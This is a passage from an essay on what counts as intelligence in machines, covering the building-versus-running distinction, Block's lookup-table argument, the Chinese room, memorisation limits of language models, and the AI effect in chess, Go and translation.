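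Li and colleagues report a 45% improvement over earlier methods in predicting later motion, and they call every step in the process "mechanical". Their result weakens the idea that choosing the variables is the part of model-building that can't be done by following rules. It isn't a clean test of discovery from nothing, though, because the language models behind the agents had trained on plenty of physics.

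Something still seems to be missing. *EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 26 partly solved scientific problems, in fields from neuroscience to plasma physics. Each agent had up to four hours to run experiments on software such as simulators and propose a mechanism that explained a puzzling observation. GPT-6 Astra scored 47.4% on predicting new measurements, close to the 48.8% for mechanisms that scientists had found. But its mechanisms supported only 29.4% of the insights that experts hoped to draw from a good explanation, compared with 42.4% for Claude Fable 5.1's mechanisms and 69.7% for the scientists'.

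That comparison probably favors the scientists, who had far longer than four hours and whose own work supplied some of the insights on the list. Even so, a gap this large suggests that a procedure can build a model that predicts about as well as the experts' model and still miss much of what the experts wanted to understand. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, think AI systems mainly lack the ability to pose the right questions and invent guiding principles.

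The critics established that BACON did only a small part of Kepler's work, but not that the rest couldn't be done by following rules, so their criticism is not enough to defend premise 2. Heeffer, who is as harsh as any of them, thinks discovery can be explained rationally and modelled by AI. When Kepler studied the bending of light, he drew a diagram and tested 11 ratios between its lines, hoping to find one that stayed constant at every angle. They all failed, although the diagram contained a correct one. Heeffer showed that a program starting from one general hypothesis about such ratios would generate all 11 and many more.

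### Knowing every legal move

In chess, the rules are a finished model of the board, but a beginner who knows them still has to search for a good move, and the number of possibilities grows enormously. A typical position in the middle of a game has about 35 legal moves. Each allows about 35 replies, and so on:

| Half-moves ahead | Lines of play | Time at a billion lines a second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 1,200 | about a microsecond |
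| 6 | 1.8 billion | 2 seconds |
| 10 | 2.8 × 10¹⁵ | 32 days |
| 20 | 7.6 × 10³⁰ | 240 trillion years |
| 80 (a 40-move game) | about 10¹²³ | about 10¹⁰⁷ years |

A program can skip lines that a sensible opponent would never allow. At best, this cuts the number of lines to roughly twice its square root, so looking 20 half-moves ahead would take about two months. According to Heeffer, programs that can beat the world champion look up to 20 half-moves ahead in the middle of a game. To do this during play, they must also guess which lines to ignore. Heeffer contrasts this with José Raúl Capablanca, a former world champion who, when asked how many moves ahead he could think, reportedly said only one, the right one.

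A supporter of the building view can take Capablanca's joke seriously and argue that a master builds a second model over thousands of games, a model of which positions are good, and that choosing a move is just running it. Some of the skill certainly lies in that model, but DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero (2017) shows how much can lie outside it. Its network, trained to judge positions and suggest moves, had a rating of 3,055 without looking ahead. When the program used the same network, unchanged, to search through possible continuations, its rating was 5,185. A player rated that far below an opponent should win about one game in 200,000.

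A defender of the building view could answer that searching is a kind of building, because the program constructs a plan for a position that is new to it. Running a model well could then include building, and there would be no clear distinction between the two. Or they could answer that searching is mechanical, as many people did when the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion. But a person who spots a winning sacrifice six moves deep is also only applying rules they already know, and it would be strange to say that this takes no intelligence.

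Building a model also depends on good choices. The If Anyone Builds It supplement points out that better predictions about physics require experiments, and experiments require planning. Someone halfway through constructing an apparatus may realise that it needs stronger magnets and have to change the plan. Even deciding what to think about next is such a choice. Excluding good choices from intelligence would therefore exclude much of model-building too.

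### Ryle's regress

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle attacked the idea that an intelligent act is really two acts, thinking out what to do and then doing it, with all the intelligence in the thinking. On this idea, a chess player makes a clever move only if they have first gone through the right principles in their head. Ryle's objection runs like this:

1. Suppose an act is intelligent only if an intelligent act of theorizing comes before it.
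2. Theorizing is also an act, and people do it well or badly.
3. So an intelligent piece of theorizing needs another one before it, which needs another, without end.
4. Nobody can complete an endless series, so nobody could ever do anything intelligently.

People do act intelligently, so the supposition must be false. Ryle added that good practice often comes before any theory of it. People reasoned well, for instance, long before Aristotle wrote down the rules.

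The building view differs slightly from the claim Ryle attacked. It can avoid his regress by holding that building a model is intelligent in its own right and that running one never is. But its supporters still have to explain why running a model doesn't count. If the reason is that someone running a model only applies what an earlier process supplied, the same is true of people who build models. Kepler applied geometry that his teachers had taught him and an ability to learn that he was born with. The credit would then pass to his teachers and to evolution, which is as mechanical as running a model.

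If the credit for applying a procedure always goes to whatever produced it, the credit passes back forever. To avoid this, the building view has to allow that applying some procedures is intelligent in itself, as Chollet does when he counts inborn learning strategies as part of intelligence. Its supporters then need some reason other than that running a finished model applies a procedure to say that running one isn't intelligent.

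Some philosophers think the regress is easy to block, because knowledge can guide an act without a separate act of consulting it. Carl Ginet pointed out that someone who knows a door opens when they turn the knob can use that knowledge by turning the knob, without first calling it to mind. But the person is then using the knowledge during the act, so this reply doesn't support the claim that all the intelligence came earlier.

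### Fluid and crystallized intelligence

Psychologists count something like both building a model and running one as intelligence. Raymond Cattell, who developed the distinction from the 1940s onwards, called them fluid and crystallized intelligence. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, such as working out which shape completes a pattern. Crystallized intelligence is the ability to use knowledge and skills already acquired, such as explaining what "reluctant" means. Fluid ability tends to peak in early adulthood and then decline, while vocabulary and general knowledge keep growing for decades. Chollet notes that Cattell's theory is central to the dominant theory of human cognitive abilities.

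The two categories don't match building and running exactly. In the Clearer Thinking interview, Bach says crystallized intelligence is more than rote learning and involves reasoning and dealing with new problems. A doctor who diagnoses an unusual case uses stored knowledge in a way that is hardly routine.

People who hold the building view have a reasonable answer to the psychologists. Cattell thought that crystallized ability grows when people invest their fluid ability in learning. Two people with similar schooling have met many of the same words, so the one who knows more of them has probably learned faster. A vocabulary test therefore partly measures past building. Chollet accepts the same reasoning about human chess players, who can only have become good by learning. The reasoning fails for a language model, which has processed far more text than any person could read, so its huge vocabulary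 isn't a sign of fast learning.

Brain injuries can separate the two abilities. In 1995, the psychologist John Duncan and colleagues described three people with frontal lobe damage who had superior scores on a standard IQ test that relies heavily on knowledge, but scored at least 20 points lower on tests of fluid intelligence. On the building view, these people had kept the products of their intelligence and lost some of the intelligence itself. That is a fair description, and it explains why someone might want a word for the ability they had lost, but it gives no reason to call what they still had mechanical.

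### Three ways to repair the argument

One repair is to make novelty the test of intelligence. Running a model on familiar cases would be mechanical, but coping with something new would be intelligent, whether or not the system followed rules. Ryle offers some support for this, writing that merely habitual acts copy earlier ones, whereas intelligent acts change in the light of earlier ones because the person is still learning. The repair also answers the objection about training, since a program that follows rules can still encounter something new.

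Deciding what counts as new is difficult. If someone types two random 12-digit numbers into a calculator, almost certainly nobody has multiplied that pair before, yet the calculator gets the answer by its usual routine. Chollet would say that the engineers had prepared for every such case. His standard is whether a system can handle situations that its developers didn't anticipate. Hackett points out that this standard is hard to apply, because developers can imagine cases that no official set of examples contains. Developers who use a language model also benefit from what it learned about the kinds of problems people set.

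Chess is a problem for the novelty test too. Most positions in the middle of a game are new, but the rules of chess cover them all, just as the rules of multiplication cover every multiplication the calculator does. If that makes the positions familiar, the test implies that finding a brilliant move takes no intelligence. The test also doesn't explain why psychologists give people credit for knowledge they use on familiar questions.

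Another option is to credit intelligence to the whole system of builder and runner. Hackett describes a computer playing chess as a human playing chess at a distance in time and space, like a puppet whose strings people pretend not to see. Barak (2023), in *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”*, suggests treating intelligence, like strength, as a property of a system. The strongwoman Olga Liashchuk can carry a 300-kilogram load 24 metres in under 20 seconds, but a much weaker person with a forklift can lift more. A commenter on the essay gave the example of social insects, which raise livestock and choose between nest sites through coordination, though no individual insect has much intelligence.

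This repair answers three of the objections. It doesn't matter that every part follows rules, or that building a model doesn't settle which move to play, because the choosing happens somewhere in the system. A person both builds and runs models, so we should expect psychologists to count fluid and crystallized ability together. Ryle's regress is harder to answer, because nothing determines where the system ends. If it includes Kepler's teachers, it could include theirs, and so on back to evolution.

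The repair also doesn't reliably give the credit to the builder. Barak gives most of it to the "forklift", the part of a language model trained only to predict text, which accounts for about 99.9% of the computation. AlphaGo Zero found moves that none of its builders could have found, so it is hard to say that they were the ones playing.

The best way to repair the distinction between building and running a model is to treat it as one of degree. Intelligence would then depend on how much a system has to work out beyond what its model already provides in usable form. By this measure, a calculator works out very little. A chess player knows the rules but must find the move, and a language model that infers a rule from a few examples in its input does some building while it runs. Kepler had to work out more, because he had to find the variables as well as the law.

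This version meets all four objections. It allows rule-following systems to be intelligent, gives credit for finding a good move, doesn't require an earlier act of theorizing, and fits the mixture of abilities that IQ tests measure. But it drops premise 2, so it no longer gives an easy verdict on frozen models. Whether a coding agent shows intelligence in fixing a bug would depend on the bug and on what the model already contained. The scale also can't just count the steps a system takes, because a program that tried every possible line of play would then rank above Capablanca.

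## The lookup table that answers every question

A machine that always replies sensibly without working anything out would be at the bottom of that scale. The philosopher Ned Block described one in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) to argue against the idea that intelligence, in the sense of having thought or reason at all, is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types.

Block imagines a team of programmers who list every conversation that two people could type in an hour and keep the ones in which one side always makes sense. To give that side a consistent personality, they might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. A machine stores the list. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types that conversation's second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that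 begin with those three sentences, and so on.

This machine would pass a one-hour Turing test, and with a longer list it would pass a longer one. Yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

Block accepts that a machine could have intelligence of its own. If programmers gave it ways of learning and solving problems, what it then worked out would be its own achievement. But if the table's reply is a clever pun, somebody on the team thought of that pun. Block compares the table to a man called Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and seems to play brilliantly because he copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board.

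### Ten words at a time

To estimate the length of the list, Block starts from 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words and guesses that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour-long conversation has 100 sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations.

Much of this is duplication. Block also describes a branching version that stores one reply for each thing the judge might have said so far, so only the judge's remarks multiply. The entropy of English gives a rough count of those. At 1 bit per character and five characters per word, a ten-word remark carries about 50 bits, which means there are about 2⁵⁰ plausible remarks of that length. Each further remark multiplies the number of replies by 2⁵⁰ again:

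| Judge's remarks so far | Replies needed | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 56 petabytes at 50 bytes each, which a large data centre could hold |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | The atoms in 13 tonnes of water |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ | About a thousand times the atoms in the Sun |
| 6 | 2.0 × 10⁹⁰ | 20 billion times the atoms in the observable universe (about 10⁸⁰) |

The true figure is far higher, because judges can type things that nobody would plausibly say. The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, lets the judge type up to 85 words a turn, mostly from a list of 10,000 common ones. He gets about 10³⁶⁷ possible remarks per turn, so fifty turns would need about 10¹⁸³⁵⁰ entries (McDermott gives 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰, apparently because of an arithmetic error).

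Block doesn't think any of this affects his argument, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is and the machine only needs to be logically possible. He adds that physics might allow infinitely divisible matter, in which case the whole tape could fit inside a human head.

### Who gets the credit for Aunt Bertha

The table is most awkward for the performance view, because for an hour it does everything in conversation that Aunt Bertha would, and anyone who judges only by achievement has to call it intelligent. Testing more kinds of task doesn't help. Block argues that because eyes and ears have limited resolution, a person's senses can receive only a finite number of different inputs in a given time, so a big enough table could control a robot that responded to all of them. On the Legg-Hutter measure, a table that copied an agent's actions would also earn the same rewards as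 the agent until its entries ran out.

One response is to add a condition about how the system works, such as that it must avoid exponential growth, in which each extra step of a task multiplies the resources needed. Block replies that this concedes his point, since the condition is about the system's internal workings. He also doubts that anyone can state it properly. If an intelligent system has to avoid exponential growth altogether, people may not qualify, because brains may only postpone it for long enough to get by. But if postponing it is enough, some cleverly shrunken table might qualify too.

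Another reply to Block's table is to treat performance as evidence of intelligence instead of a definition of it. Copeland and Proudfoot, whom McDermott quotes, read Turing as claiming only that in the actual world, where Block's table doesn't exist, a machine that does well in the test thinks.

A supporter of the compression view can object that the table isn't intelligent because it compresses nothing. This objection has to be about how many bits the machine actually stores, because the table may have a low Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose a one-gigabyte program talked like Aunt Bertha and always gave the same reply to the same conversation. With a few extra lines to run it on every possible conversation, it would print the entire table. The table's shortest description would then be hardly longer than a gigabyte, although the table itself wouldn't fit in the universe.

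On the building view, we should ask who made the table. *GAZP vs. GLUT* (2008), a blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, discusses this question for consciousness, but much of the reasoning also applies to intelligence. Nearly all possible tables contain gibberish, so something must explain why this one contains good conversation. If somebody computed the entries from a description of a human brain, the table is like a mobile phone that relays a person's voice. If somebody generated tables at random and picked out a good one, the explanation lies in whatever did the picking. If a philosopher stipulates that a good table turned up by chance, the good conversation comes from that stipulation. Yudkowsky thinks a table that really arose by chance wouldn't be conscious.

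Block agrees that an accidental table would lack intelligence, but his reason is that it processes information in such an elementary way, not that its answers are second-hand. If the table lacks intelligence because something else did the building, then so does every trained network whose weights are frozen. But a frozen network does a great deal of processing, so it could still be intelligent if the table's fault is that it does almost none.

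### The Chinese room

John Searle published a similar thought experiment in 1980, but his argument applies to all programs, not just the extremely simple one that Block describes. Searle imagines himself, knowing no Chinese, in a room with a book of rules for manipulating Chinese characters. People slip messages under the door, he follows the rules, and his replies convince them that there is a Chinese speaker inside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* separates two conclusions. The narrow one is that programming a computer may make it seem to understand language but doesn't produce understanding. The broad one is that human minds aren't computational systems.

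A common response is that the system made up of Searle and the book understands Chinese, even though Searle doesn't. Searle answers that he could memorise the book and still not understand a word of Chinese.

David Dowe and Alan Hájek responded by proposing an extra requirement for the Turing test, first in the technical report *A computational extension to the Turing Test* (1997) and then in a 1998 conference paper. A machine would have to talk convincingly and also have a compressed representation of the subject it was talking about. A book that listed a reply to every message would be too long to pass. A book short enough to pass would have to capture regularities in the language and in the world it describes, which on the compression view is most of what understanding is.

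The requirement rules out the table, but a judge can't check it through conversation alone, and the title of the 1998 paper calls the proposal "non-behavioural". Not everyone would accept that a compact program that talks well must be intelligent, either. Block imagines a computer that predicts what a person would type by calculating the movement of every particle in the person's body. That program could be fairly short, and it could run for a decade as easily as for an hour, because it solves the same equations over and over. Block thought it was arguably unintelligent, though he later said this went too far.

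### Two books for adding up

The computer scientist Hector Levesque thinks Searle's reply about memorising the book depends on a book that can't exist. In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), he replaces Chinese with arithmetic. A person who can't add sits in a room and receives sheets of paper, each listing twenty ten-digit numbers. Book A has ten billion chapters, one for each possible first number. Each chapter has ten billion sections, one for each possible second number, and so on for all twenty numbers, with the correct total at the end. The person can give correct totals by looking them up, and still couldn't add after memorising the book.

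Book A would need 10²⁰⁰ entries. A partial copy would be useless, because a book with 10²⁰ entries would have about one chance in 10¹⁸⁰ of covering a randomly chosen sheet.

Book B is a pamphlet containing a grid with the sums of all pairs of single digits, and four short procedures for working through the columns from right to left and carrying. Levesque says that somebody who memorises it has learned to add, even if they have never heard of addition or don't know that the marks are numbers. Book B is also a compressed form of Book A, since a short program that applied Book B's procedures to every possible sheet would print Book A.

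Levesque claims that any book that could exist and would produce fluent Chinese conversation is like Book B, so anyone who memorised it would learn the language. The arithmetic case makes this plausible for conversational skill, but the claim is less convincing for meaning. Someone who adds without knowing that the marks are numbers is still adding, but someone who produces perfect Chinese sentences about dogs without knowing that they are about dogs is in the position Searle described.

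### Exposing a table in under a minute

Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, accepts that Block is right in principle. But in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), he works out how long a Turing test has to be to expose any table that could physically exist, and argues that a judge who allows a tiny chance of error can rule the table out.

The first step is to infer a general ability from a sample of conversations. Suppose a machine can handle only half of all possible conversations. Its chance of handling at least three-quarters of a random sample of 100 is at most about 1 in 500, and for a sample of 1,000 it is about 1 in 10²⁷. A machine that does well on the sample can therefore almost certainly handle most of the untested conversations.

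The second step is to let the table fill the universe. Shieber allows one bit of storage in every Planck volume, a region about 10⁻³⁵ metres across, and generously rounds the total up to 10²⁰⁰ bits. The number of possible conversations doubles with each bit of text, so this much storage can cover only conversations of up to log₂ 10²⁰⁰, or about 664, bits. At 5 bits a word, that is about 133 words, or 40 seconds of speech. Infinitely divisible matter wouldn't help, because on current physics a region's surface area limits the information it can hold. Even if the universe could store 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times more than Shieber allowed, a test of about 800 words would be enough to exceed the table's capacity.

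*There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) also takes account of the speed of light. Entries stored more than 40 light-seconds away can't reach the judge within a 40-second test, so most of the universe is useless as storage. This lowers the limit on the length of test a table could cover to about 27 seconds. A table a mile in radius that stored a terabit in every cubic centimetre could cover less than six seconds.

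Shieber's sampling argument assumes that the judge picks at random from all possible conversations. Real judges tend to ask predictable things, so a small store of good answers could last much longer against an unimaginative judge. Block suggested combining a few stored conversations with the tricks used in ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords. McDermott replies that nobody has shown how such tricks could substantially reduce a number like 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ without turning into serious AI research. Shieber argues that Block's table is no reason to deny that a compact machine that passes the test is intelligent, but he doesn't claim to prove that it is.

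In his 2011 essay *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Scott Aaronson points out that Block's table proves a computer program could, in principle, pass a test of any fixed length. A sceptic must therefore argue either that passing wouldn't show thought or that any program that passed would be hopelessly large or slow. The second argument depends on how a program's size and running time grow with the length of the conversation. Doubling that length doubles the storage a program needs for a transcript, but squares the number of entries in a lookup table. Philosophers who say "in principle" tend to treat these two kinds of growth alike, which Aaronson thinks is a mistake.

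### Unrolling Aunt Bertha

McDermott asks whether the table would be unintelligent if it existed. He first supposes that an ordinary program could have all of Aunt Bertha's beliefs and abilities, leaving aside whether it would be conscious. The program reads a remark, updates its beliefs, replies, and repeats the cycle.

Compilers, which translate code into a form that computers can run, sometimes speed up a program by "unrolling" its loops. If a program adds three digits by running a loop three times, a compiler can write out the three steps instead. It could then replace those steps with a list of 1,000 answers, one for each combination of digits. McDermott shows that a series of such changes would turn the Aunt Bertha program into Block's table, because an hour-long test has a limited number of rounds. The replies stay the same throughout, and he sees no plausible point at which the program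 stops being intelligent.

Arguments of this form are risky, since a man can go bald without any one hair making the difference. This one also has a more specific problem. McDermott refuses to consider a table compiled by actors who imagine every possible conversation, because the judge would be talking to the actors after a delay. But filling in the ready-made replies means running the Aunt Bertha program on every possible conversation. If running the program counts as thinking, the thinking happened then, and the table is a recording of it, just as the actors' table would be a recording of theirs.

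McDermott is more convincing about why the table seems stupid. People picture a clerk looking up answers in a book and notice that the clerk understands nothing. The clerk is only one part of the machine, so McDermott says the fair comparison is between a person and the whole table.

### What a trained network has room for

A language model is too small to be a table of Block's kind. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 takes up about 1.1 × 10¹¹ bits, or a ten-thousandth of a bit for each plausible ten-word opening remark. A network of this size also can't store the sums of all 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers, so if it reliably adds such pairs, it must be calculating the sums.

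A network can memorise less than its file size suggests. In 2025, John Morris and colleagues trained language models on random strings of bits. Random strings have no patterns to learn, so a model can compress them only by memorising them, and the number of bits saved shows how much it has stored. As the researchers added more strings, the total memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Models trained on real text memorised individual passages until they ran out of room, then memorised less of each passage and relied more on general patterns.

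At that rate, the same version of Llama 2 could store about 3 gigabytes. Its training text was 2 trillion tokens, or roughly 8,000 gigabytes. Even if that text compressed as well as Wikipedia did in the tests by Delétang and colleagues, it would take up about 700 gigabytes, more than 200 times what the model could store.

Models do store some text word for word, though, especially text that appears many times in the training data. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, could reproduce at least 1% of its training text. Another group reported in 2025 that the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 had memorised almost all of the first Harry Potter book. When a model correctly answers a famous exam question, it may therefore be retrieving a stored answer, much as Block's machine does.

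The argument from size rules out a stored reply for every input, but not stored procedures. Book B is only a pamphlet, and a large network has room for an enormous number of procedures that short. Chollet describes language models in much the same way, as stores of memorised functions. By Levesque's standard, such a network has the skills it displays, because someone following Book B is adding. Chollet could agree, since his objection is that the network can't write a new procedure when none of its stored ones fits.

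## Tasks once thought to need intelligence

Levesque's pamphlet can teach a person to add, and hardly anyone thinks that adding by pamphlet takes much intelligence. Chess used to seem different. When a computer beat the world champion in 1997, people who admired chess players for their intelligence had to decide what to make of it, because these claims can't all be true:

- Playing chess that well takes intelligence.
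- The computer plays chess that well.
- The computer isn't intelligent.

The same conflict arises whenever a machine takes over mental work, such as translating or proving theorems. Resolving it requires giving up one of the claims.

| Claim given up | What follows for the chess computer | Who takes this way out |
|---|---|---|
| The task takes intelligence | A machine can play superb chess with no intelligence at all | The deflationary view |
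| The machine does the task | It does something that only looks like playing chess | A few critics of AI |
| The machine isn't intelligent | It has some intelligence, at least for chess | The performance view |

Chollet also partly gives up the claim that the task takes intelligence. On his account, learning chess or writing a program to play it takes intelligence, but running the finished program does not. A supporter of the compression view has to look at how the machine works, giving little credit to a program that wins by enormous search and more to one that translates well because it has compressed a great deal of text.

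The least popular option is to deny that the machine does the task. Halpern, in *No Ghost in the Machine*, writes that the computer "does not play chess at all", because chess evolved to test human powers such as concentration, memory and the ability to sit still for hours. By that reasoning, a person who never got tired and never forgot a position wouldn't be playing chess either. The argument is even less plausible for translation, because a customer who asks a machine to translate a contract into French gets a contract in French.

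### Chess before and after Deep Blue

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored and wanted to talk about poetry (quoted in Davis, *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*). The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had earlier distinguished chess from checkers, which he thought machines could play. Seymour Papert, in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, found "nothing but muddle" in Dreyfus's explanation of the difference.

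Other people who dismissed the 1997 result had never been impressed by chess. Gonçalves (2025) writes in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* that Alan Turing was happy to use chess as a first test of machine intelligence until critics dismissed it in 1949 as rule-bound and demanded language instead. Bolter (1984) wrote that computers could already defeat any amateur, and that AI programmers found chess "too mechanical and specialized".

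IBM's Deep Blue, which examined about 200 million positions a second, won a game against the champion, Garry Kasparov, in February 1996 but lost the match. In the 1997 rematch it won two games, drew three and lost one. Kasparov said he had "sensed a new kind of intelligence" across the board. Hofstadter had already drawn the opposite conclusion after the 1996 game: "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't."

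Hofstadter said that a machine can play chess without deep thinking, just as a plane can fly without flapping its wings. In a 1997 article excerpted in Afflictor's *Saying That Deep Blue Doesn’t Really Think*, McDermott used the same comparison to argue the opposite. He wrote that saying Deep Blue doesn't really think is like saying a plane doesn't really fly because it doesn't flap. The analogy can't settle whether Deep Blue thinks, because Hofstadter compares thinking to flapping and McDermott compares it to flying. McDermott's better argument was a reply to people who told him that grandmasters don't examine 200 million sequences a second. He asked how they knew, since people are unaware of most of what goes on in their minds.

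Davis points out that Deep Blue couldn't answer whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one (it can't, because bishops move diagonally), or even what checkmate is. A person who plays chess well can answer both immediately. This is a good reason to think Deep Blue chose its moves without using most of what a human player knows.

Selmer Bringsjord gave a different reason in *Chess is Too Easy* (MIT Technology Review, 1998). He argued that chess is easy "from a purely logical perspective", because a mindless procedure that followed every line of play to the end would never lose. This argument is too broad, because it would also make every theorem easy to prove. A program could generate every string of symbols in order of length and run a proof checker on each until it found a proof.

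Bringsjord proposed storytelling as a better test. A machine and a master storyteller would each write a story of fewer than 500 words from the same opening sentence, and a judge would try to tell which was the machine's. In one example, Gregor wakes to find that his right arm has become a tentacle. Bringsjord's own program, Brutus.1, wrote tales of betrayal in universities but couldn't have attempted the Gregor story because it knew nothing about insects. He predicted that machines would never win because he thought good fiction needs an author who knows what experiences feel like. Chatbots can now write a passable story about Gregor, but whether they can match a master is still an open question.

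### Go, translation and exams

In *AI as Sport*, McCarthy (1997), one of the founders of AI, complained that programmers had replaced thought with computing power in chess and said that this wouldn't work for Go, which has up to 361 moves in a position. Go players divide the board into regions, analyse each one and then consider how they interact. McCarthy called this "absolutely necessary for Go", and nobody knew how to make computers do it well. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Its engineers hadn't programmed it to divide the board, but it had learned to judge positions from millions of examples and may have learned something like McCarthy's regions.

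*The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) recounts that Dreyfus listed translation among the stagnating fields in the 1960s. In 2018, Hofstadter tested Google Translate with a sentence about a couple who own two of everything, including "his car and her car". French uses the same word, *sa*, for "his" and "her" before *voiture*, so a translator has to notice the contrast and find another way to express it. The program's French meant "his car and his car". Hofstadter concluded that it processed text without understanding any of it. Current language models translate the sentence easily.

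Machines also came to do well on exams, though the results are less clear. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored in about the top tenth on the American bar exam. Eric Martínez later argued that the comparison group contained many people retaking the exam after failing it. Against a more typical group, he put GPT-4 at about the 69th percentile overall and the 48th on the essays. In 2024, Bob Carpenter's *Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do* revisited a 2021 magazine article that listed things AI couldn't do. One was to say what a man ate if he ordered a steak at a restaurant and left a big tip. GPT-4 mostly got questions like that right, but it still couldn't learn continuously, which was also on the list.

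Hofstadter stayed sceptical for a long time. In 2007, he thought a self-driving car was closer to a thermostat than to a human mind. In 2013, according to Longreads' *The man who would teach machines to think*, he said Deep Blue's chess revealed nothing about how people play. He also wrote that GPT-3 had no concepts behind the scenes. *Douglas Hoftstadter concerned about AI xrisk* includes that verdict alongside his later words.

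In the 2023 interview transcribed in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, Hofstadter listed chess, Go, translation, answering difficult questions and writing poetry as goals that machines had reached one after another, and said his core beliefs were collapsing. He had never expected deep thinking from a network in which signals travel only one way. After Deep Blue, he had stopped claiming that chess takes thought, and now he was close to giving up the claim that the machines don't think. But within weeks, according to The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the "nature of truth"* (2023), he called it an illusion that machines could validly replace human authors.

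### The AI effect

Around 1970, the computer scientist Larry Tesler summed up this pattern, according to his *CV*, as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." People usually misquote this as "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet", which is a joke about a field of research. Tesler explained that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so to them whatever a machine or an animal can do must be something other than intelligence.

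Researchers use the term "AI effect" for the tendency to stop regarding a task as thinking once a computer can do it. In *Machines Who Think*, the historian Pamela McCorduck wrote that every time somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, "there was a chorus of critics to say, 'that's not thinking'". She later said that the central issue was "the social, not scientific, definition" of thinking, and that it mattered most to intellectuals whose identity depended on their intelligence.

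Apart from vanity, people may deny that a machine is intelligent because they understand how it works. Turing noticed in 1948 that when people can explain and predict an object's behaviour, they have "little temptation to imagine intelligence" in it. One person may therefore find a machine intelligent while another, who has worked out its rules, does not. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) reports that in 1962 Joseph Weizenbaum, who later built the chatbot ELIZA, described observers who admire a program's behaviour until they learn how it works, and then call it "merely mechanical". As with the calculator, "mechanical" here shifts from meaning that the process follows rules to meaning that it is stupid.

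The AI effect shows that people have a motive for deciding that a task doesn't need intelligence after all, but they can reach the right conclusion for a bad reason. Many chemists once thought that only living things could make the compounds found in living bodies. In 1828, Friedrich Wöhler made urea, a component of urine, from an inorganic salt. The sensible conclusion was that making urea doesn't require life. After many more such results, chemists stopped believing that living things contained a special ingredient for making these compounds.

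The deflationary view has a weak and a strong form, which match these two stages. The weak form is that a particular task turned out to be doable without most of what people need to do it. The strong form is that no task needs a special ingredient.

### Competence without comprehension

The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls much of this "competence without comprehension". A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest, which secures it all the food, without knowing why. Automatic lifts do the job of the human operators they replaced. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) makes a similar point about homing pigeons, which can return from over 100 kilometres away without anyone calling the individual bird intelligent.

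Dennett thinks evolution built human comprehension out of many small competences, none of which involves comprehension, and that comprehension comes in degrees. He doesn't conclude that machines can't comprehend. A supporter of the strong form who follows Dennett therefore has to take a more modest view of human intelligence too. They can still use "intelligence" to mean a great deal of flexible competence, but that is close to the performance view.

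Someone could object that people do have a special ingredient. In *Why People Think Computers Can't*, Marvin Minsky described the common belief that creativity needs a magical "gift" that nobody can explain. If that were true, machines couldn't be creative, because programmers can explain what their machines do. Pothos and Widdows name four ingredients, besides language, of humanity's greatest achievements: invention, complex inference, embodiment and self-awareness. They think chatbots fall short only on the last two. But a chatbot without a body or self-awareness can still translate a contract, so most tasks evidently don't need them.

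Moravec's paradox independently supports the weak form. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that it is fairly easy to make computers match adults at checkers and intelligence tests, but very hard or even impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* quotes this along with Steven Pinker's shorter version, "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard". The usual explanation is that seeing and moving evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while evolution has had almost no time to shape our ability to do algebra.

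How clever someone has to be to do a task is poor evidence of what the task itself requires. Multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers takes a few million tiny steps, which would keep a person busy for weeks, but a cheap phone can do more of these multiplications in a second than a person could in a lifetime. People find them hard because their brains are badly suited to the work. Moravec's observation is dated in one respect, since machines now recognise objects in photographs very well, but this part of the argument doesn't depend on which tasks are currently hard for machines.

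### Widening the board

If a machine relies on a shortcut, a small change to the task that blocks the shortcut should make its method fail, though a person who understood the task would cope. In 1997 McCarthy suggested such a change for chess, a board 8 squares deep and 32 wide. He thought people would play almost as well as before, because they would treat the board as several regions. Programs like Deep Blue would be unable to search deeply. If the wide board had four times as many pieces, and so about 140 legal moves instead of 35, looking six half-moves ahead would mean examining 7.5 trillion lines instead of 1.8 billion. A machine that checks a billion lines a second would need about two hours instead of two seconds.

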